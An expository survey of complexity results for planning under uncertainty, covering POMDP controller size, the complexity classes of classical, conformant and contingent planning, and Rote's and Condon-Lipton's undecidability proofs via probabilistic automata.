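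### No compact controller that is always optimal

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even years of planning in advance probably cannot, in general, produce a small device that then chooses every action quickly.

Suppose that for every POMDP, the results of advance computation, which may take any amount of time, can be stored in a string d of polynomial length. Suppose also that a fixed program can use d and the history so far to compute an optimal action in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that PSPACE would then equal the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

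The hierarchy is a sequence of classes that begins with NP. A problem in NP is to decide whether there is a short string that passes a fast check. At the second level, the problem is to decide whether there is a short string that passes a fast check whichever second short string it is paired with. Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all". A quantified Boolean formula can have as many alternations as it has variables, and theorists expect that no fixed level of the hierarchy contains the problem of deciding whether such formulas are true. Nobody has proved this, or even that P and PSPACE differ.

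The proof starts by turning a quantified formula into a POMDP as described above. If the formula is true, an optimal controller never incurs a cost. If it is false, every controller incurs a cost in at least one case. The formula is therefore true exactly when there is a string d such that, for all choices of the clause and all coin tosses, program A incurs no cost when it uses d. Simulating the 2n + 2 steps checks any single case quickly. The question contains one "there is" followed by one "for all", however many alternations the formula had, so it belongs to the second level. Since every problem in PSPACE reduces to such formulas, all of PSPACE would be at that level.

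The string d can contain anything, including the full description of the POMDP. In that case A is a planner that calculates each action only when it is needed. Under the same assumption, the result rules out that approach too, which is consistent with Rintanen's argument that choosing one action at a time is no easier in the worst case.

A policy that is hard to find need not be long. Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, illustrates this with the halting problem, where the answer is a single bit but no algorithm can find it in every case. Claims about the size of optimal policies therefore need their own proof. Liberatore gives one for compactly stated problems in which the planner sees the whole state, and he notes that neither his result nor the one from 1987 implies the other.

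Liberatore also shows why such results have to rest on an unproven assumption. If P and PSPACE were equal, a program could compute the best next action in polynomial time from the problem and the history, and that program would itself be a compact, fast and optimal controller. He proves this for problems with a visible state, and the reasoning also works for a hidden one. Proving the limit on controllers without an assumption would therefore also prove that P and PSPACE differ.

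Like other worst-case results, this one leaves room for individual POMDPs with tiny optimal controllers, such as the tiger problem.

### Controllers that are nearly optimal

The 1987 result does not settle whether a slightly suboptimal controller could be much smaller. Liberatore reports that Allender and colleagues had shown that near-optimal policies can also be too large to store for compactly stated problems with a visible state. Golowich and colleagues proved a corresponding result for POMDPs in an appendix to their 2022 paper.

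The controller's expected total reward may fall short of the best possible by a fixed amount ε, with each single reward between 0 and 1. The string d may also be longer than polynomial, up to a quasi-polynomial length of 2 to the power (log n)ᶜ for any constant c. For n = 1,000 and c = 2, that is about 8 × 10²⁹, far more than any computer could store but still tiny compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Even under these generous terms, they found that such controllers cannot exist for all POMDPs unless the exponential hierarchy collapses to its second level. This hierarchy is built like the polynomial one, but with exponentially long strings and exponential time to check them. The earlier result rests on a different assumption, that PSPACE does not collapse to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Complexity theorists consider both collapses unlikely.

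The old proof does not work for nearly optimal controllers. It relied on a controller that never incurs a penalty when the formula is true, but a nearly optimal one may sometimes incur one. Golowich and colleagues therefore begin with a reduction by Lusena and colleagues that leaves a wide gap between the yes and no cases. It turns any yes-or-no question in PSPACE into a POMDP whose best value is at least some number p if the answer is yes, and less than p − 3ε if the answer is no.

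To test a proposed controller, a computer simulates many runs and averages the total rewards. In expectation, a nearly optimal controller earns at least p − ε if the answer is yes, while every controller earns less than p − 3ε if the answer is no. The computer accepts if the average is at least p − 2ε, and a polynomial number of runs is enough to make this decision correct with probability at least 2/3. Every question in PSPACE would then have a proof of quasi-polynomial length that a computer could check by random sampling, and by known theorems the exponential hierarchy would collapse.

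Sampling would be useless with the 1987 construction, because a true and a false formula can differ by only one outcome in 100 billion. The new result still concerns a guarantee for all POMDPs. The same paper's main theorem shows that near-optimal controllers with quasi-polynomial descriptions exist if the observations are always informative enough.

### How the class changes with memory, sight and encoding

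Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, extended the work of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis into a systematic survey of variants. The variants differ in what the planner sees, what kind of policy it may use, how the problem is written down, and how many actions there are relative to the number of states. They showed that almost every variant is complete for a known complexity class.

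When the problem is written out in explicit tables and the planner sees only part of the state, planning is PSPACE-complete if the policy may depend on the whole history. It is NP-complete if the policy may depend only on the latest observation, with or without the number of steps taken. Such a policy fits in a small table, so a computer can again check a proposed solution quickly.

Restricting a planner to its latest observation can make an easy problem hard. Lusena and colleagues sketch a proof using a process with no randomness, in which each state stands for one appearance of a variable in a clause. The planner sees only the variable's name and answers "true" or "false". If the answer satisfies the clause, the process moves to the next clause. If not, it moves to the next variable in the same clause, or to failure if none are left. The planner gets a reward when it has passed every clause.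 A planner without memory must give the same answer every time it sees the same name, so it gets the reward only if its answers satisfy the whole formula. A planner that counted its steps would always know where it was in the formula, and could answer differently when a variable came up again.

A designer can also require the policy to have a short description while still allowing it to use the history. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, a companion paper from the same year, shows that this restriction lowers the problem from PSPACE-complete to NP^PP-complete. The class PP lies between NP and PSPACE and contains questions such as whether at least half of all possible outcomes are successes. The planning problem is in NP^PP because it can be solved by guessing a short policy and then answering a question of that kind to evaluate it. The improvement is modest, since NP^PP contains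 the entire polynomial hierarchy, and the best short policy may be worse than the best policy overall.

The effect of the encoding depends on how many steps the planner has. The table below gives the complexity classes for planners that may use everything they have seen. "Few steps" means polynomially many in the length of the description, and "many steps" means roughly as many as there are states, which is exponential in the length of a compact description. NEXP, nondeterministic exponential time, is the counterpart of NP in which both the proposed solution and the check may be exponentially long.

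| What the planner sees | Explicit tables | Compact, few steps | Compact, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole state | P | PSPACE | EXP |
| part of the state | PSPACE | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| nothing | NP | NP^PP | NEXP |

For compactly described problems with few steps, planning with full sight is in the same complexity class as planning with partial sight. The hidden-clause construction uses explicit tables, where recording the values of all n variables would take 2ⁿ states. The process instead tracks a single clause and hides it, so the planner must satisfy every clause. A compactly described state can hold all n values, so the process can evaluate the whole formula at the end without hiding anything. Working backwards doesn't help the planner, because there are exponentially many states to go through. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) cites the partial-sight theorem for these problems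 as the closest precedent for its result on which information a planner can do without.

When the planner has many steps, hiding part of the state raises the class again, from EXP to EXPSPACE. The algorithm can still walk through the tree of outcomes, but it has to keep a whole sequence of actions and observations in memory, and each sequence is now exponentially long. These problems are intractable whether or not P and PSPACE differ. If the number of steps has no limit, planning with a hidden state becomes undecidable.

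## 1994–2004: compactly stated problems, with no observations and with some

Researchers who build planning programs usually set no limit on the number of steps. They describe the world with yes-or-no variables and a list of actions, state a goal, and ask whether some plan is guaranteed to reach the goal. Four results between 1994 and 2004 settled how hard this question is. The first concerned a planner that knows everything, and the last concerned one that sees only part of the state and cannot predict what its actions will do.

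### Classical planning

In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that classical planning is PSPACE-complete. STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, describes each action by the conditions that must hold beforehand and the conditions it makes true or false. To prove hardness, Bylander simulated a computer with polynomial memory, much as Rintanen's tutorial does.

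The other half of the proof shows that polynomial memory is enough, even though a plan can be exponentially long. With n variables there are 2ⁿ states. The shortest plan never visits a state twice, because cutting out the loop would make it shorter, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To decide whether such a plan leads from state s to state t, the algorithm tries every possible halfway state m. For each one, it checks whether m can be reached from s in at most half as many steps, then reuses the same memory to check whether t can be reached from m in the same way. After n halvings only single steps remain, which are easy to check.

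The algorithm therefore stores about n halfway states at a time, each n bits long. For 20 variables that is roughly 400 bits, but the algorithm could make as many as 2⁴²⁰ checks. An ordinary search that marks every visited state would need about a million marks and finish quickly. The halving search is useful only for proving how little memory the problem needs, and the same argument works for the harder problems below.

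Classical planning stays PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions, both positive, and changes at most two conditions. If actions can only make conditions true, the problem is NP-complete, because a plan never needs more steps than there are conditions. Bylander found polynomial-time methods only under severe restrictions, one of which covers a slightly modified version of the toy-block problem. He called the results "not encouraging" for general-purpose planners, but he also cited a separate analysis of his own in which most instances could be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about their distribution.

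### Unpredictable effects, with full sight

When an action can have several outcomes and the planner sees the whole state after each one, a list of actions is no longer enough, because the right next action depends on what has happened. Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, proved that deciding whether some plan reaches the goal with a required probability is EXP-complete. The problem is PSPACE-complete if plans may take only polynomially many steps. Littman also showed that several notations for such problems translate into one another with at most polynomial growth, so the result does not depend on which of them is used.

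When success must be certain, exponential time is enough because the computer can work backward from the goal. It starts with the set of goal states, adds every state in which some action can lead only to states already in the set, and repeats this until there is nothing more to add. A plan with a bounded number of steps exists if the final set contains every possible starting state. Each round adds at least one state, so a problem with 20 variables requires at most about a million rounds.

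Littman proved hardness by a reduction from a two-player game. Rintanen's *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004) gave a more direct proof based on alternating machines. Such a machine has "there is" points, where it accepts if at least one continuation leads to acceptance, and "for all" points, where every continuation must lead to acceptance. In the planning problem, the planner chooses the continuation at a "there is" point by picking one of several actions with predictable effects. At a "for all" point, the only available action has an unpredictable outcome, and the plan needs a branch for each possibility. A plan guaranteed to reach the goal exists exactly when the machine accepts.

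Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer published a theorem in 1981 that alternating machines with polynomial memory solve exactly the problems in EXP. Their power can be explained as a game between two players arguing about a computation with exponentially many steps. One player claims that a certain memory cell holds a certain symbol at the end. That symbol depends only on a few neighbouring cells one step earlier, so the player must state what those cells held, and the opponent picks one of these claims to challenge. The argument moves back one step at a time until it reaches the input, where the last claim can be checked directly. If the original claim is false, at least one of the supporting claims is false at every step, so the opponent can challenge a false claim each time until they reach the input. The players need to remember only one cell and one moment at a time, which takes polynomial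 memory.

### From states to sets of states

In conformant planning the planner sees nothing, so its plan is a fixed list of actions again. It can keep track of the set of states that are still possible, and each action turns one such set into exactly one other. Conformant planning is therefore like classical planning with sets in place of states, as Rintanen points out, but there are far more sets than states. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ states and 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of states:

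| Variables | States | Sets of states, including the empty set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Writing down a single set of states can take one bit per state, which is 32 bits for five Boolean variables, 128 kilobytes for 20 and about 137 gigabytes for 40.

In their 1999 conference paper *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, Haslum and Jonsson used these counts to show that exponential memory is enough. A plan that produces the same set twice contains a removable loop, so the shortest plan has at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps. The halving search then needs 2ⁿ levels, each storing a set of 2ⁿ bits, so its total memory is exponential in n.

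If the input is instead an explicit table of N states, a set of states takes only N bits, and the same search runs in polynomial memory. *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning* (2016) places conformant planning in PSPACE and attributes the apparent conflict with Haslum and Jonsson's result to the use of explicit tables. This is also consistent with Rystsov's theorem that deciding whether a given subset of a machine's states can be merged is PSPACE-complete.

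### Conformant planning as a question about patterns

To show that conformant planning is also EXPSPACE-hard, Haslum and Jonsson began with a problem about regular expressions with exponents. A regular expression is a pattern built from letters by joining smaller patterns, offering alternatives and allowing repetition. For example, the pattern "(a² or b²)²" matches the four strings aaaa, aabb, bbaa and bbbb. The exponents are written in binary, where a million takes only 20 digits, so a short pattern can describe very long strings. Theorists already knew that deciding whether such a pattern matches every string over its alphabet is EXPSPACE-complete.

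Haslum and Jonsson turn the pattern into a machine that reads a string letter by letter, guesses how to fit it to the pattern, and uses counters for the exponents. The planning problem has variables for the machine's state and counters, and one action for each letter. The machine's guesses become unpredictable effects of these actions, and the goal is for the machine to end in a non-accepting state.

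A plan is then a string of letters. It is certain to reach the goal only if no sequence of guesses leads to acceptance, which means the pattern does not match the string. So a conformant plan exists exactly when the pattern fails to match some string. Deciding the opposite of a question takes no more memory than deciding the question itself, so conformant planning is as hard as the pattern problem.

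Two restrictions bring the problem down to PSPACE-complete. In one, the effect of every action is certain and does not depend on the current state, although the planner may know arbitrarily little about the starting state. In the other, each variable is always either known or completely independent of the rest. Under either restriction, the combined effect of a sequence of actions has a short description, and the shortest plans are at most exponentially long. The problem reaches its full difficulty when the effects of actions depend on hidden variables, which ties the unknown value of one variable to that of another.

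### A tape stored one cell at a time

Rintanen found a more direct proof, which works even if every action's effect is certain and only the starting state is unknown. In the proof, the planning problem simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer. The machine has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a small internal state. For each combination of internal state and symbol, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the next internal state.

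Bylander's proof has variables for the contents of every cell. That is impossible here, because the tape is exponentially long and the planning problem must stay small. Rintanen's version stores only one cell, using variables for:

- the internal state of the machine;
- the position of the head, in binary;
- the position of the stored cell, in binary;
- the symbol in the stored cell.

For a tape of about a million cells, each position takes 20 variables. A machine with three internal states and five symbols, including the blank and the end-of-tape marker, therefore needs 48 variables instead of more than a million.

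The stored cell may be any cell on the tape. Its position is fixed throughout a run and unknown to the planner. The machine's input determines the rest of the starting state. The goal is to bring the machine into an accepting internal state.

Each pair of an internal state q and a symbol s has one action, which carries out the machine's rule for reading s in state q. The action is possible only if the internal state is q and, when the head is on the stored cell, that cell contains s. When the head is anywhere else, there is no symbol to check. The action updates the internal state, moves the head and, if the head was on the stored cell, rewrites the stored symbol.

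The planner has to choose an action for a particular symbol at every step, without being able to see the tape. Rintanen's later tutorial contains a small machine that shows how this works. Its input is u v u v, and its head starts on the first cell in internal state q1. The columns for cells 1 to 4 show the stored symbol in the case where that cell is the stored one:

| Action | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Head now on |
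|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | u | v | u | v | cell 1 |
| read u in q1 | v | v | u | v | cell 2 |
| read v in q2 | v | w | u | v | cell 3 |
| read u in q3 | v | w | v | v | cell 4 |

Suppose the second action in the plan were "read u in q2" instead. The action would be possible if the stored cell were cell 1, 3 or 4, because the head is on cell 2 and there would be nothing to check. But if the stored cell were cell 2, which contains v, the action would be impossible and the plan would fail. A conformant plan must work in every case, so this one is not valid.

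The same happens at every later step. A plan that contains an action for the wrong symbol fails in the case where the stored cell is the one under the head. A valid plan must therefore record the machine's computation exactly, from the input to an accepting state. If the machine rejects its input, runs forever or runs out of tape, no valid plan exists.

The set of possible states has one member for each tape cell, so the set contains the whole tape even though no single state does. Each row of the table above shows the tape at that moment. Rintanen hides which cell will be checked, so the planner has to get all of them right. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had used a similar idea in 1987, when they hid which clause would be checked so that the planner had to satisfy all of them.

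These plans can be very long. A machine that counts in binary on a million tape cells takes more than 2^1,000,000 steps to go through all the numbers that fit. The corresponding planning problem has only about 50 variables, and its only valid plan has an action for every step.

Since the proof needs only deterministic actions, other researchers have used it to show that related problems are hard. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) considers a planner that must either hide its goal from an observer or make it obvious. Deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, with hardness shown by a reduction from planning without observations.

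### Adding observations and branches

Haslum and Jonsson left open how hard planning becomes when the plan can branch on partial observations. They showed that a limited form of branching, a list of if-then rules, could be built into a conformant plan by adding a few control variables and some actions. Separately, they built observations into a problem that had none by duplicating the variables, so that one copy described the world and the other described what the planner knew. Rintanen settled the general question by proving that contingent planning is 2-EXP-complete.

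The easier half of the proof is showing that doubly exponential time is enough. Each set of possible states becomes a single state of a larger, fully observable problem, as with the beliefs of a POMDP. An action leads from one set to another, and the observation that follows determines which one. Methods for fully observable planning take time polynomial in the number of states. The larger problem has 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, so they take doubly exponential time.

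To prove hardness, Rintanen combines the stored cell with the alternating machines described above. The machine now has an exponentially long tape as well as "there is" and "for all" points. The planner chooses between actions at the "there is" points, and unpredictable effects determine what happens next at the "for all" points. As before, each action is for a particular symbol and cannot be taken if the head is on the stored cell and that cell contains a different symbol.

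The planner needs to know which continuation occurred at a "for all" point, so it can observe the machine's internal state, the symbol last written and the direction in which the head last moved. These observations identify the continuation but give no information about the position of the stored cell, because each action updates them in the same way wherever that cell is. The planner must therefore track the whole tape separately along every branch. A valid plan exists exactly when the alternating machine accepts. Alternating machines with exponential memory solve exactly the problems in 2-EXP, again by the theorem of Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer.

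### Plans that contain loops

The argument so far assumes that plans have no loops, but some problems can be solved only by a plan with a loop. If the goal is to throw a six, no fixed number of throws is certain to be enough. But a plan to keep throwing until a six appears reaches the goal with probability 1, as long as every throw has some chance of a six, and Rintanen counts this as success.

Plans with loops do not correspond exactly to machine computations, because a machine that runs forever does not accept, while a plan that could run forever may still count as valid if the probability of its doing so is zero. Rintanen therefore adds a counter that makes any plan fail if it runs for too long. Under full observability, the counter only has to reach 2ⁿ, which takes n + 1 extra variables. Under partial observability, it must reach about 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which has exponentially many binary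 digits, too many to store.

The solution is to store only one digit of the counter, in a position that the planner doesn't know. Adding 1 to a binary number changes one digit from 0 to 1 and all the digits to its right from 1 to 0. Before each step of the machine, the plan has to indicate which digit changes from 0 to 1. Suppose the count goes from 5 to 6, or from 0101 to 0110 in binary, so that the correct answer is the second digit from the right. If the plan indicates the first digit, it fails when that digit is the stored one, because it is already 1. If the plan indicates the fourth, it fails when the second digit is the stored one, because that digit is 0 and all the digits to the right of the fourth should be 1. So a valid plan must count correctly, and the counter then rules out endless loops.

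### Six cases

Rintanen also asked how much of the difficulty comes from unpredictable effects. The following table gives his results for problems with several possible starting states:

| What the planner sees | Actions with certain effects | Actions with unpredictable effects |
|---|---|---|
| the whole state | PSPACE | EXP |
| nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| part of the state | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

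If the planner sees the whole state and its actions are deterministic, an algorithm can check each starting state separately, reusing the same memory. If there is only one possible starting state, all three entries in the column for deterministic actions are PSPACE, because the planner can work out the current state without observations.

The entry for partial observability and deterministic actions is EXPSPACE. As with reset words, deterministic actions never increase the number of possible states, and observations only divide the set of possible states into parts. If a planner with five Boolean variables starts with all 32 states possible, the sets at the ends of all the plan's branches contain at most 32 states in total, however the plan branches. A computer can store all these sets at once in exponential memory and run a version of the halving search on the whole collection.

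This limit disappears when actions have unpredictable effects. On every branch, an observation can reduce the set of possible states to a few, and the next action can make it large again. The number of branches can then far exceed the number of states, and they no longer all fit in exponential memory.

Hiding the state raises the complexity of planning from PSPACE to EXPSPACE when effects are certain, and from EXP to 2-EXP when they are unpredictable. In both cases the required memory grows from polynomial to exponential, though in the second case this is memory on an alternating machine. Both increases are proven, since PSPACE is known to differ from EXPSPACE and EXP from 2-EXP. Branching on unpredictable effects adds alternation, which raises PSPACE to EXP and EXPSPACE to 2-EXP. Nearly all specialists expect the classes in each of these pairs to differ as well, but nobody has proved it.

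### Why certain success keeps the problem decidable

A computer can always solve these problems in principle because the plan must be certain to succeed, so only the possible outcomes of an action matter, not their probabilities. The plan to throw a die until it shows a six works whether the die is fair or loaded, as long as a six is possible. The planner's knowledge is a set of states, and there are finitely many such sets. A conformant plan gains nothing by returning to a set it has already produced, so a search that finds no plan can stop after finitely many steps and report that none exists.

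If a plan needs to succeed only with a probability of, say, 0.9, the planner has to track a probability for every state. There are infinitely many such probability distributions, and a longer plan might always raise the chance of success, so the problem is undecidable without a time limit. Rintanen notes that this is true of any fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

Certain success is the natural requirement in some applications. Rintanen mentions manufacturing and engineering, where designers can often change the system so that a guaranteed plan exists. Haslum and Jonsson mention games and other settings with independent agents, because a planner may have no statistics about what those agents will do. But the requirement is very strict. In the tiger problem, each sound comes from the wrong side 15% of the time, so listening never rules out either door. The set of possible states never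 shrinks, and no plan is certain to avoid the tiger, although a sensible policy does well on average.

### Proven lower bounds and very long plans

Bylander's theorem makes classical planning intractable only if P and PSPACE differ. The results for unpredictable effects and for hidden states do not depend on that assumption. Every correct algorithm must use more than polynomial time on some fully observable problems with unpredictable effects, exponential memory on some conformant problems, and doubly exponential time on some contingent problems.

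These bounds depend on allowing very long plans. If a conformant plan may have only polynomially many steps, the problem is to decide whether there is a short list of actions that works for all starting states and outcomes. One "there is" followed by one "for all" puts the problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which is inside PSPACE. Haslum and Jonsson had shown that polynomial memory was enough for this case and asked whether it was PSPACE-hard. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) credits Baral and colleagues (2000) and Turner (2002) with placing it at the second level. It is therefore PSPACE-hard only if the hierarchy collapses. Rintanen's tutorial places contingent planning at the same level if the whole branching plan must have polynomial size.

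The limit on steps also explains why these results are in higher complexity classes than those of Mundhenk and colleagues for compactly stated problems. With exponentially many steps, they found NEXP for a planner that sees nothing and EXPSPACE for one that sees part of the state. Without a limit, the results are EXPSPACE and 2-EXP. Rintanen attributes the lower classes to the limit on plan length. Haslum and Jonsson compared their own EXPSPACE result with the NEXP one and concluded that planning is significantly harder when the planner does not know the probabilities, but the two results differ in plan length as well as in the use of probabilities. Without the limit, the version with probabilities is harder, since it is undecidable for any required probability of success below 1.

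A plan with 2 to the power 1,000,000 steps is too long to carry out, so the practical question is usually whether a reasonably short plan exists. Answering that is still at least NP-hard, and many planning programs don't try to guarantee success. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), which uses contingent planning as its starting point for robots that maintain equipment on the Moon, describes a common alternative to working out a full branching plan. The program assumes values for the variables it doesn't know, makes a classical plan based on them, and follows it until an observation contradicts an assumption. Then it plans again. Each round requires only classical planning, but the goal may become unreachable if the program takes an irreversible action based on a false assumption.

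## 1999–2026: with no time limit the problem is undecidable

No algorithm can decide, for every planning problem, whether there is a plan, of any length, that reaches the goal with probability above 0.9. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon announced this theorem in 1999. In the journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003), they present it as the answer to a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis raised in 1987.

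The same holds for other ways of scoring a policy that may run forever. No algorithm can decide whether some policy does better than a given number when the score is:

- the total reward, with or without discounting;
- the average reward per step in the long run;
- the probability of never entering a forbidden state.

*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that the theorem applies both to planners that see part of the state and to planners that see nothing. Planning without observations is easier than planning with partial observations when the number of steps is fixed, but no algorithm solves either problem when the number of steps is unlimited.

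A computer can still find a good plan if there is one. It can work out the best chance of success for plans of one step, then two, then three, and stop as soon as the chance passes 0.9. If no plan is good enough, this search never ends, and by the theorem no general method can always detect this. When success must be certain, the search does end, because there are only finitely many sets of possible states.

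### A plan as a word

The proof uses an older result about probabilistic finite automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a word letter by letter. Each letter moves it to a random next state, with fixed probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. Some states are accepting, so each word has some probability of leaving the automaton in one of them.

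A probabilistic automaton is a POMDP without observations, as Fijalkow points out in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (2017). The letters are the actions and the word is the plan. To turn acceptance into reaching a goal, we can add a "stop" action that leads from accepting states to the goal and from all other states to a dead end.

The emptiness problem is to decide whether any word has an acceptance probability above a given threshold. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that it is undecidable. Rote (2024) surveyed the known proofs in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* and found that almost everyone credits the result to Azaria Paz. Paz reproduced the proof in a 1971 textbook and acknowledged Nasu and Honda only in the notes. Condon and Richard Lipton found an independent proof in 1989, which Madani and colleagues later spelled out in detail.

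### Matching two rows of words

The shortest proof of the theorem starts from a puzzle called the Post Correspondence Problem. The player gets a list of pairs of words and can use each pair any number of times. The goal is to choose a sequence of pairs so that joining the first words gives the same string as joining the second words.

For example, let pair 1 be (a, ab) and pair 2 be (ba, a). The sequence 1, 2 is a solution, because a + ba and ab + a both spell "aba". The sequence 2, 1 is not, because it gives "baa" and "aab".

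No algorithm can decide for every list whether a solution exists. One can design the pairs so that both rows spell out the steps of a computer program, with one row a step behind the other. The shorter row can catch up only if the program stops, so an algorithm that decides whether a solution exists would also solve the halting problem.

In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, a conference paper from 2025, Günter Rote turns each pair of words into an action. He writes the letters a and b as the digits 11 and 12 and reads each word as a decimal fraction, so that "aba" becomes 0.111211. Let 0.v and 0.w be the fractions for the two rows, and let |v| be the number of digits in the first row. Adding a word u to the first row changes its fraction to

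0.v + 10^(−|v|) × 0.u.

The squares of the two fractions, and their product, follow similar rules. A six-by-six matrix for each pair can therefore hold everything needed to update them, and multiplying the matrices of several pairs gives the matrix for the joined words. From the final matrix, Rote reads off the number

t = 10^(−2|v|)/99 − (0.v − 0.w)².

If the two rows match, the squared difference is zero and t is positive. If they differ, t is negative, because the digits 11 and 12 keep the fractions of different words far enough apart. The fractions are closest when one row is the beginning of the other. Their difference is then at least 0.11 × 10^(−|v|), and its square is at least 0.0121 × 10^(−2|v|), which is just larger than the first term, about 0.0101 × 10^(−2|v|).

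For the two pairs above, the numbers are:

| Sequence of pairs | First row | Second row | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | ab | −0.0000004 |
| 2, 1 | baa | aab | −0.0001 |
| 1, 2 | aba | aba | +0.00000000000001 |

### Turning the matrices into probabilities

These matrices cannot serve as actions yet, because their entries do not form probabilities. Rote changes coordinates so that every column adds up to 1, then adds a seventh state so that every row does too. He removes the remaining negative entries by mixing 1% of each matrix with 99% of a matrix that sends every state to each of the seven states with equal probability.

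Even this much scrambling preserves the information about the words, because the entries of Rote's starting vector add up to zero and a scramble turns any such vector into zeros. So when the product of the mixed matrices is multiplied out, every term that contains a scramble vanishes, leaving the original result divided by 100 once for each pair in the sequence.

The starting vector must also become a set of probabilities. Rote adds 2 to each of its seven entries and divides by 14, which moves the threshold from 0 to 1/7. After a sequence of m pairs, the automaton accepts with probability

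1/7 + 0.01ᵐ × t/14.

This exceeds 1/7 exactly when t is positive, that is, when the rows match. A method for deciding whether some plan succeeds with probability above 1/7 would therefore solve the Post Correspondence Problem.

The empty plan always passes the test, because both rows are empty and therefore match. Rote prevents this by using versions of the puzzle in which every solution must begin with one particular pair that appears nowhere else. He builds that pair's action into the starting probabilities, so every plan starts with the pair already in place.

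### Seven states and six fixed actions

The number of actions depends on which version of the puzzle the proof uses. Turlough Neary showed in 2015 that the puzzle is undecidable with only five pairs. Rote found an error in the proof and a way to repair it. Building one pair into the starting probabilities leaves four actions, but their transition probabilities vary from one instance to the next.

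Rote's more striking result keeps all the actions fixed. It uses a version with seven pairs, due to Yuri Matiyasevich and Géraud Sénizergues, in which only the first pair has to vary. Rote builds that pair into the starting probabilities, which leaves six fixed actions. The abstracts of the paper and of its longer 2024 version give five, but the theorem, the table of results and the proof all give six. Five fixed actions are enough in a variant with six states, where Rote also builds the last pair into the problem and each final state has a fractional payoff instead of counting as success or failure.

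There is a single system with seven hidden states, six actions and fixed probabilities for which no algorithm can solve the planning problem. Only the initial belief differs between instances. The complexity results for a limited number of steps describe how effort grows with problem size, but here the number of states and actions stays the same, and instances grow only in the number of digits needed to write the seven starting probabilities.

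If the planner has only two actions, the problem is already undecidable with 18 states. Volker Claus proved in 1981 that the emptiness problem is decidable for automata with two states. Rote could not prove undecidability for fewer than six states, even with more general automata, and suspects that doing so would take a completely different approach.

### Does the theorem concern only tiny differences?

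A practical planner might object that it makes no difference whether a plan's probability of success is slightly above or below 1/7, and Rote's construction supports this objection. The margin by which a solution exceeds 1/7 shrinks by a factor of 100 for each pair in the sequence and by a further factor of 10,000 for each letter of the matching word. The solution "aba", which uses two pairs and three letters, exceeds 1/7 by about 7 × 10⁻²⁰.

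The formula for the acceptance probability also shows that the choice of plan barely affects the chance of success. The two fractions can never differ by more than about 0.12, so every plan in the seven-state problem succeeds with a probability within about 0.00001 of 1/7. Rote acknowledges that every proof derived from Nasu and Honda's depends on such small differences.

Rabin's early work showed that if all acceptance probabilities stay at least some fixed distance from the threshold, an ordinary automaton without randomness can recognise the words that pass. However, Fijalkow cites a 1977 proof by Alberto Bertoni and colleagues that no algorithm can tell whether a given threshold has such a gap around it.

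### A version with a wide gap

Condon and Lipton's proof answers the objection. In *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness* (2009), Lipton recalls that Condon posed the problem to him during a winter visit to Madison. The problem is to decide, given two matrices of probabilities, whether some product of them has a certain entry above 2/3 or every product has that entry below 1/3. Lipton first guessed it was decidable, because similar problems he had worked on were. He changed his mind after reading a paper by Rūsiņš Freivalds on automata that toss coins.

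The proof uses a machine with two counters, each holding a whole number. At each step the machine checks which counters are zero, raises or lowers each counter by 1 as its rules require, and changes its internal state. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that such machines can compute anything a computer can, so no algorithm can decide whether a given one ever halts.

The planner's actions are the symbols in a record of the machine's run, with each counter value written as a row of identical symbols. The record is correct if it follows the machine's rules from the start to a halt. An automaton with finite memory can check almost everything about the record, but it cannot compare the lengths of two long rows, so Condon and Lipton use coin tosses for that comparison.

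Rote's survey describes the test with four coloured coins. For two rows of lengths i and j, the automaton tosses:

- a red coin 2i times;
- an orange coin 2j times;
- a blue coin and a green coin i + j times each.

A coin is lucky if it lands heads every time. If red or orange is lucky and neither blue nor green is, the verdict is "different". If blue or green is lucky and neither red nor orange is, the verdict is "same". In all other cases there is no verdict.

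If the rows are equally long, the automaton tosses all four coins the same number of times, so the two verdicts are equally likely. If the lengths differ, it tosses either red or orange less often than blue and green. For lengths 10 and 22, it tosses red 20 times and blue and green 32 times each. Red is lucky about once in a million attempts, but blue or green is lucky only about once in two billion, so "different" is roughly 2,000 times as likely as "same". The coins would be less reliable for differences smaller than 12, so the automaton also compares the remainders when the lengths are divided by 12, which catches every such difference.

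A record of m steps requires 2m such comparisons. The automaton declares the whole record correct if every comparison gives "same", and incorrect if every comparison gives "different". For a correct record, the two verdicts are equally likely. A single error anywhere makes "incorrect" at least 2,000 times as likely as "correct".

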